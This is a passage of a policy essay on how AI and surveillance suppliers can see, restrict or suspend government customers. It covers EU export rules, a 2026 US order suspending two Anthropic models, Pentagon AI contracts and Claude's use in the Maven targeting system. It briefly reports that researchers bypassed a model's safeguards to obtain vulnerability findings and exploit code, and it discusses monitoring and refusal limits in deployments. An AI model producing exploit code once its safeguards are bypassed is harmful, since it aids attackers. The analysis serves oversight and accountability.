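The EU controls surveillance exports mainly through its 2021 regulation on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence to send listed items outside the EU. The list includes systems for controlling spyware and equipment for intercepting phone calls. National authorities issue the licences and can later suspend or revoke them. A supplier that loses its licence may be unable to send software updates or replacement parts, which can weaken a system the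 customer already has.

Article 5 also covers surveillance technology that is not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the technology may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks show that a customer intends such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. In October 2024, the European Commission published guidance on how to carry out these checks.

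Article 5's reporting duty gives companies a reason not to investigate their customers thoroughly, because those that do will have more to report. The duty covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. Ordinary cloud storage is not such a product, so Article 5 would probably not have applied to Unit 8200's recordings in the Netherlands, whatever the unit did with them. Article 5 also excludes sales within the EU, so a European intelligence agency can buy from a European supplier without the duty applying.

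The regulation has applied since September 2021 and has no end date. Its effect depends heavily on the national authorities. In 2014, for example, under earlier export rules, Italy quickly withdrew controls on Hacking Team, an Italian company, after it complained.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

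The order restricted access by foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The damage was limited because few customers could have come to depend on models that were three days old, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users.

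The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, the report did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, and the shutdown was out of proportion to the evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government could easily repeat its tests.

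Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious activity and contribute to standards for later models. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

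Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to some models and to notify it of significant patterns of misuse. Such notice could help the government respond if a foreign intelligence service misused Claude, but if an American agency did, Anthropic would be reporting the misuse to the same government responsible for it.

Unlike customers suspended for misuse, those affected by the shutdown had not been accused of anything, so they had nothing to explain and no conduct to change. Microsoft took weeks to review its records and invited the Israeli ministry to respond, whereas Anthropic had to cut off access at once. Its customers regained access because the company improved its safeguards and satisfied the government.

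### How governments prepare for a cut-off

A government whose supplier switches off a product overnight may not care much whether the reason was human rights or export policy, since it loses the service either way. Governments have responded by writing protective contracts, keeping services on their own territory and finding other suppliers.

The case of the International Criminal Court (ICC), an intergovernmental body, shows how this fear spreads. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court as a whole. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from Germany.

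Microsoft had already tried to reassure European governments in April 2025 by promising to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with them. Such a promise would help against an order like the one in June 2026 only if a court blocked the order in time, and Anthropic had to comply with that one the same day.

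A national cloud offers more protection because local staff run it in local data centres. In France and Germany, domestic companies have set up versions of Microsoft's cloud for public bodies. If the United States ordered Microsoft to leave, the operators could presumably keep the servers running for a while, but would eventually need security updates. Google and Amazon also built data centres in Israel for Nimbus. Local servers make it easier for a government to keep its data, but not necessarily to keep using a foreign company's AI services.

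The Pentagon is trying to avoid depending on one AI developer. Toh and Mullins report that its technology chief, Emil Michael, concluded from the Anthropic dispute that one company cannot control the military's rules and policies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's close relationships with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. But a contract with a second developer does not in itself give commanders a working replacement. Toh and Mullins cite media reports that the military now relies more broadly on OpenAI's models but is still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

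Civilian agencies have prepared for similar problems. GSA's March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data and conversation histories in common formats, so that agencies could move them to another system. Suppliers would also have had to make reasonable efforts to provide at least 30 days' access to a major new model before withdrawing the old one. These terms would have given an agency time to adapt to an ordinary product change, but not to a sudden suspension.

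An agency that runs an open model on its own machines has the most complete protection against a cut-off, because no supplier can switch the model off remotely. Mali's intelligence service and some Chinese police operations already used local models, though fear of a cut-off may not have been their main reason, since secret agencies also prefer to keep their data in-house. There is better evidence that a cut-off motivated the banned users whom Anthropic saw move to open models after losing access to Claude.

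### Which rules make suspension over abuse more likely

Biden's spyware order is the best designed of the rules that press suppliers to act, because it distinguishes between a company that keeps serving an abuser and one that stops. But it matters only to spyware companies that want to sell to the US government. The Entity List can do a company much more damage, but a company gets no clear credit for dropping one bad customer. A supplier that fears being listed may find it safer to leave whole countries, as Sandvine did, than to investigate individual agencies. Leaving reduces future abuse there, but it also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong.

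The EU's export rules give a company a legal reason to refuse a customer, mainly before a sale or when the customer needs something new. A legal reason is easier to explain to an angry ministry than a moral objection. But the exporter often has to discover the abuse first, and an official has to be willing to act on it.

Nimbus creates the strongest incentive against suspension. A supplier would reportedly have to pay a penalty for suspending service even if it had conclusive evidence that Israel had broken the supplier's usage rules. American lawful-use terms are less severe, because a company can decline the contract and, as far as the published texts show, would not owe a fixed penalty for a suspension. Still, developers may drop their restrictions before they sign to avoid losing government business. Microsoft evidently saw a wider danger in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and filed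 a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, as IHRB notes.

The United States penalises foreign spyware companies for what their customers do, while pressing its own AI suppliers to leave decisions about use to the government. One argument for treating them differently is that American agencies answer to Congress and the courts, while many of NSO's customers face no comparable oversight. But the spyware order gives a spyware company credit for suspending an abusive agency, and neither the lawful-use terms nor the June order does the same for an AI developer.

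Sudden government orders may also make it harder for suppliers to suspend customers over abuse. After June 2026, a foreign ministry has good reason to ask an American supplier for a contract that forbids any interruption. If the supplier agrees to a term as broad as the one in the Nimbus contract, it gives up the right to suspend service when the ministry breaks the rules. A narrower term could prohibit cut-offs for political or commercial reasons but still allow suspension after an agreed investigation of misuse.

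## What an AI developer can see and switch off in a government deployment

A contract that allows suspension after an investigation helps an AI developer only if the developer can find out what the customer did and then stop the misuse. Both depend on where the model runs. A government agency can use the developer's own service, a government cloud that another company runs, a classified network, or a downloaded copy of the model's weights.

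### Four arrangements

Individual contracts vary, but the usual division of control looks like this:

| Arrangement | Who holds the usage records | Who can read them | Who can disable the model | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer's staff, unless the contract restricts them | Developer | Developer |
| Another company's government cloud | Agency and its contractors, on the cloud company's machines | Agency and the contractors it authorises | Agency or cloud company | Developer can withhold a new model, agency can decline one |
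| Classified network | Agency | People with clearances, including the developer's staff if the contract allows | Agency, and the developer if it runs the service | Same as above |
| Downloaded weights | Agency | Agency | Agency | Developer can withhold later versions but cannot recall the copy |

Anthropic has worked under the first two arrangements. In the ordinary commercial version of Claude, its safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov, which the Pentagon uses through other companies' platforms, has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but the tool cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic would not know about a surge in high scores unless somebody told it.

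The cloud company may not know about misuse either, because agreements like AWS's generally bar it from looking at customers' data. The agency and its contractors may then be the only ones who know, and they have the least reason to report it.

Anthropic can refuse to supply a newer model, but the agency keeps the old one, which the company cannot shut down. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that updates need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, and that the Pentagon was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change Claude unilaterally.

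A developer can still see some of how its model is used on a classified network. OpenAI says that it runs its own safety filters in its classified deployment and has cleared staff involved. If so, it may see more there than Anthropic saw of Claude Gov. How much a developer can see therefore depends less on the network's secrecy than on whether the contract lets it operate the service and its filters.

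A developer has the least control when an agency downloads the model's weights. It may not know that the agency is using its model. A licence can forbid surveillance, but the developer would have to learn of a breach from somebody else and then go to court. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but an agency with competent engineers can retrain the model to remove them.

### The terms OpenAI has published

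OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The contract language that OpenAI quotes is looser than this list. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed to also ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including the use of personal data bought from companies. They had not formally signed this language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it in early March. OpenAI says intelligence agencies such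 as the NSA would need a new agreement.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the deal permits anything the government considers legal. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the government could not loosen the limits later by changing them. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but does not tie the contract to the current versions of the surveillance laws it names.

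OpenAI's and Anthropic's surveillance limits also protect only Americans. A US agency that used either company's model to analyse the phone calls of millions of foreigners, as Unit 8200 reportedly did with Azure, might not break any of that company's announced limits.

OpenAI's technical terms are stronger. The Pentagon gets the models only through the cloud, so it cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. It says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its limits, partly by running classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by type. Outsiders cannot check how much its staff may see. Biddle obtained an amended contract, but the government had blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight".

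The same contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands and help users apply the models. They may notice misuse that no classifier would catch. But their main job is to make the system useful, and they may face the same secrecy rules as Microsoft's cleared employees in Israel.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", but that it does not expect to. The published terms include no right to suspend part of the service, no notice period and no standard of proof. OpenAI controls the filters, so it might partly make up for this by blocking one kind of request and leaving everything else running. The Pentagon might well see such a block as the kind of interference it accused Anthropic of planning.

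Refusals matter more in deployments that the developer cannot monitor, because a model can refuse a request even when no one at the company can see it. The Pentagon has tried to reduce refusals. The Intercept obtained a contract document that described national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The February contract has a section with the same heading, but the text is blacked out, so the denials are hard to test.

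### Google and the other suppliers

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "all lawful use", including on classified networks. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept control of its own. These details come from a report in The Information, not a published contract.

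The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that critics think this makes the contract's guardrails largely symbolic. The veto clause may be less important than they suggest, because a supplier can give up any say over individual operations and still forbid certain uses. Anthropic offered the Pentagon almost the same wording on 4 March, while it was still trying to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons. Google's promise to change its filters on request is the larger concession, because filters can work even when Google cannot see what the military is doing.

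A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company provides access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", under standard industry practices and terms. Google could presumably cut off access where it runs the servers, but the statement does not cover when the contract would allow this or what Google's staff can see.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal and later resigned, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had proposed his own framework for military work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says the company never evaluated it.

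Fortune (2026) reported that by May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. Less is known about what these companies can see. The xAI and Google documents that Biddle obtained have no section on oversight, but the government had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear.

### Claude in the Maven targeting system

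During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and help match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026). The war began the day after Trump banned Claude, while the Pentagon was still phasing it out.

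Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That day, 28 February, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children, Amnesty International reported. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

In June Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike: "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed this principle.

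The Next Web objects that Amodei cannot know whether the military followed the principle if he doesn't know how it used the model. He may have known that Maven's procedures require a person to approve each target, but he could not tell from that how carefully anyone checked this one. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many officers probably worked at the same time, so the average doesn't show how long each decision took. A log of approvals could show this, and it would be the best evidence of whether human review had become a "rubber stamp", as Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute fears.

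Anthropic had no such log. It supplied the model, Palantir built the system around it, and Central Command decided what to strike. Anthropic had faced the same problem after the Venezuela raid, when one of its executives had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude, according to Scientific American. A developer that has to get information from its customer's contractor may damage the relationship just by asking.

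Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). US officials had also thought it unlikely that AI was to blame, Karen Hao told Science Friday, citing The New York Times. Later press reports, citing US officials, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir's statement is compatible with these accounts, since software that works as designed can still recommend a school as a target if its information is out of date. But outsiders cannot test the statement without the military's records, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

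Even with full access to those records, Anthropic might not have had grounds to suspend anyone. Its policy forbids letting Claude choose and attack targets on its own, and a strike that a person approved by mistake does not break that rule. But the company would have known whether its model had contributed to the deaths and whether it needed a stricter policy.

In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an interest in showing that its platform does not depend on one model, and media reports cited by Toh and Mullins suggest a harder transition. If Sankar is right, though, a developer that withdraws its model from a targeting system may have little lasting effect.

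### An illustrative rule for uncertain evidence

A developer with incomplete records has to weigh the risk of suspending an innocent agency against the risk of letting abuse continue. The following rule illustrates this tradeoff with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the agency is misusing the model, *C* the harm from a wrongful suspension, and *H* the harm from continued misuse that a suspension would prevent.

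If the developer suspends, it does harm only if the agency is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Suspension is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which happens when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a full suspension would do 40 units of harm to an innocent agency and prevent 60 units of harm by a guilty one. Suspension is then justified if the probability of guilt is above 40 / (40 + 60), or 40 percent. A narrower suspension might do only 10 units of harm and still prevent 50, which lowers the threshold to 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17 percent. A detailed newspaper report from a reliable source could be enough to meet that lower threshold, even if the developer thought the agency was probably innocent.

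The narrow option also changes when a full suspension makes sense. It leaves 10 of the original 60 units of harm unprevented, so a full suspension prevents slightly more abuse but does four times as much harm to an innocent agency. With these numbers, a full suspension is better only when the probability of misuse exceeds 75 percent.

The rule leaves out retaliation, which a government may inflict whether or not it is guilty. If the developer expects to lose 10 from retaliation in either case, the threshold for a full suspension rises from 40 to 50 percent. A government could then protect itself from suspension by making bigger threats. For this reason, a developer should give its own losses less weight than harm to the people under surveillance, although a small company that ignores its losses may not survive.

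It also leaves out the possibility that the customer will switch to a rival. If a guilty agency could continue half of its abuse with another model, suspension would prevent harm of only 30, and the threshold would rise to about 57 percent. If switching also halved the harm from wrongly suspending an innocent agency, the threshold would fall back to 40 percent. These effects also depend on how quickly the agency can switch. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. After months of security testing, the Pentagon did not approve it for unclassified work until the end of August, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

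A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure *C* and *H* in the same units. A wrongful suspension might leave soldiers without a warning, while continued misuse might send a dissident to prison, and the developer would be trading one group's safety against the other's. The rule also treats the decision as final, even though the developer could often wait a few days for better evidence.

### An invented case

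Suppose a newspaper reports that an agency is using an AI model to transcribe and summarise the intercepted calls of everyone in a city. The agency replies that it analyses only the calls of suspects, under court orders. The agency's contract, unlike the published American terms, forbids mass surveillance of civilians of any nationality.

If the agency uses the developer's own service, the developer can take six steps:

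1. Preserve the records. The developer stops the automatic deletion of the agency's prompts, uploads and account logs before it contacts the agency.
2. Notify the agency. It sends a senior official the allegation and the contract term at issue, and asks the agency to keep its own records too.
3. Ask questions. It asks whose calls the agency analyses, how it chose them and which court approved the interception. It then compares the answers with the records. Files sorted by court order would support the agency, while files sorted by neighbourhood would support the newspaper.
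4. Suspend narrowly. If the probability of misuse is above the lower threshold, the developer blocks bulk analysis of calls and leaves unrelated work running, much as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. It could exempt calls for which the agency supplies a court order.
5. Allow a reply. The agency gets two weeks, say, to explain the records or propose a safer way to continue.
6. Get an independent review. A security-cleared expert, whom both sides chose when they signed the contract, examines the evidence and recommends whether to restore the service.

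The third step could invade people's privacy, because the developer's employees might read transcripts of private calls that the agency may have had no right to collect. They should start with file names, volumes and the instructions to the model, and let the outside expert read any transcripts.

When its model runs on another company's government cloud, the developer has almost no records of its own to preserve. On the first day, it can write to the agency and the cloud company to ask them to keep the prompts and risk scores. The cloud company's billing records might show a sudden increase in audio processing, but not whose calls the agency processed. The developer would have to rely on the agency's answers until the independent expert could examine the records. It also could not suspend anything itself, so its contract would need to require the cloud company to disable a specific function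 on request. The Pentagon would probably resist such a clause, given its efforts to stop Anthropic from making unilateral changes.

On a classified network, what a developer can see and block depends on the contract. A developer that runs its own classifiers could detect and block bulk analysis of calls, and its cleared engineers could question the users directly. Those engineers might not be allowed to tell their managers what they found, but the contract could let them report one of three conclusions to headquarters (misuse, no misuse or unable to tell) without operational details. A developer without classifiers or cleared staff on the network could only send questions and wait for the expert. Unless the abuse is severe, the agency should get a short warning before any block takes effect, because an abrupt change could disrupt a legitimate operation.

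If the agency has downloaded the model's weights, the developer can preserve only its own emails and support records. It can notify and question the agency, but the agency has little reason to answer, and an independent expert could get access only with the agency's consent or a court order. The developer can stop technical support and refuse to supply a custom version, but neither step would interrupt the analysis of calls. If the developer releases its next model publicly, the agency can download that one too.
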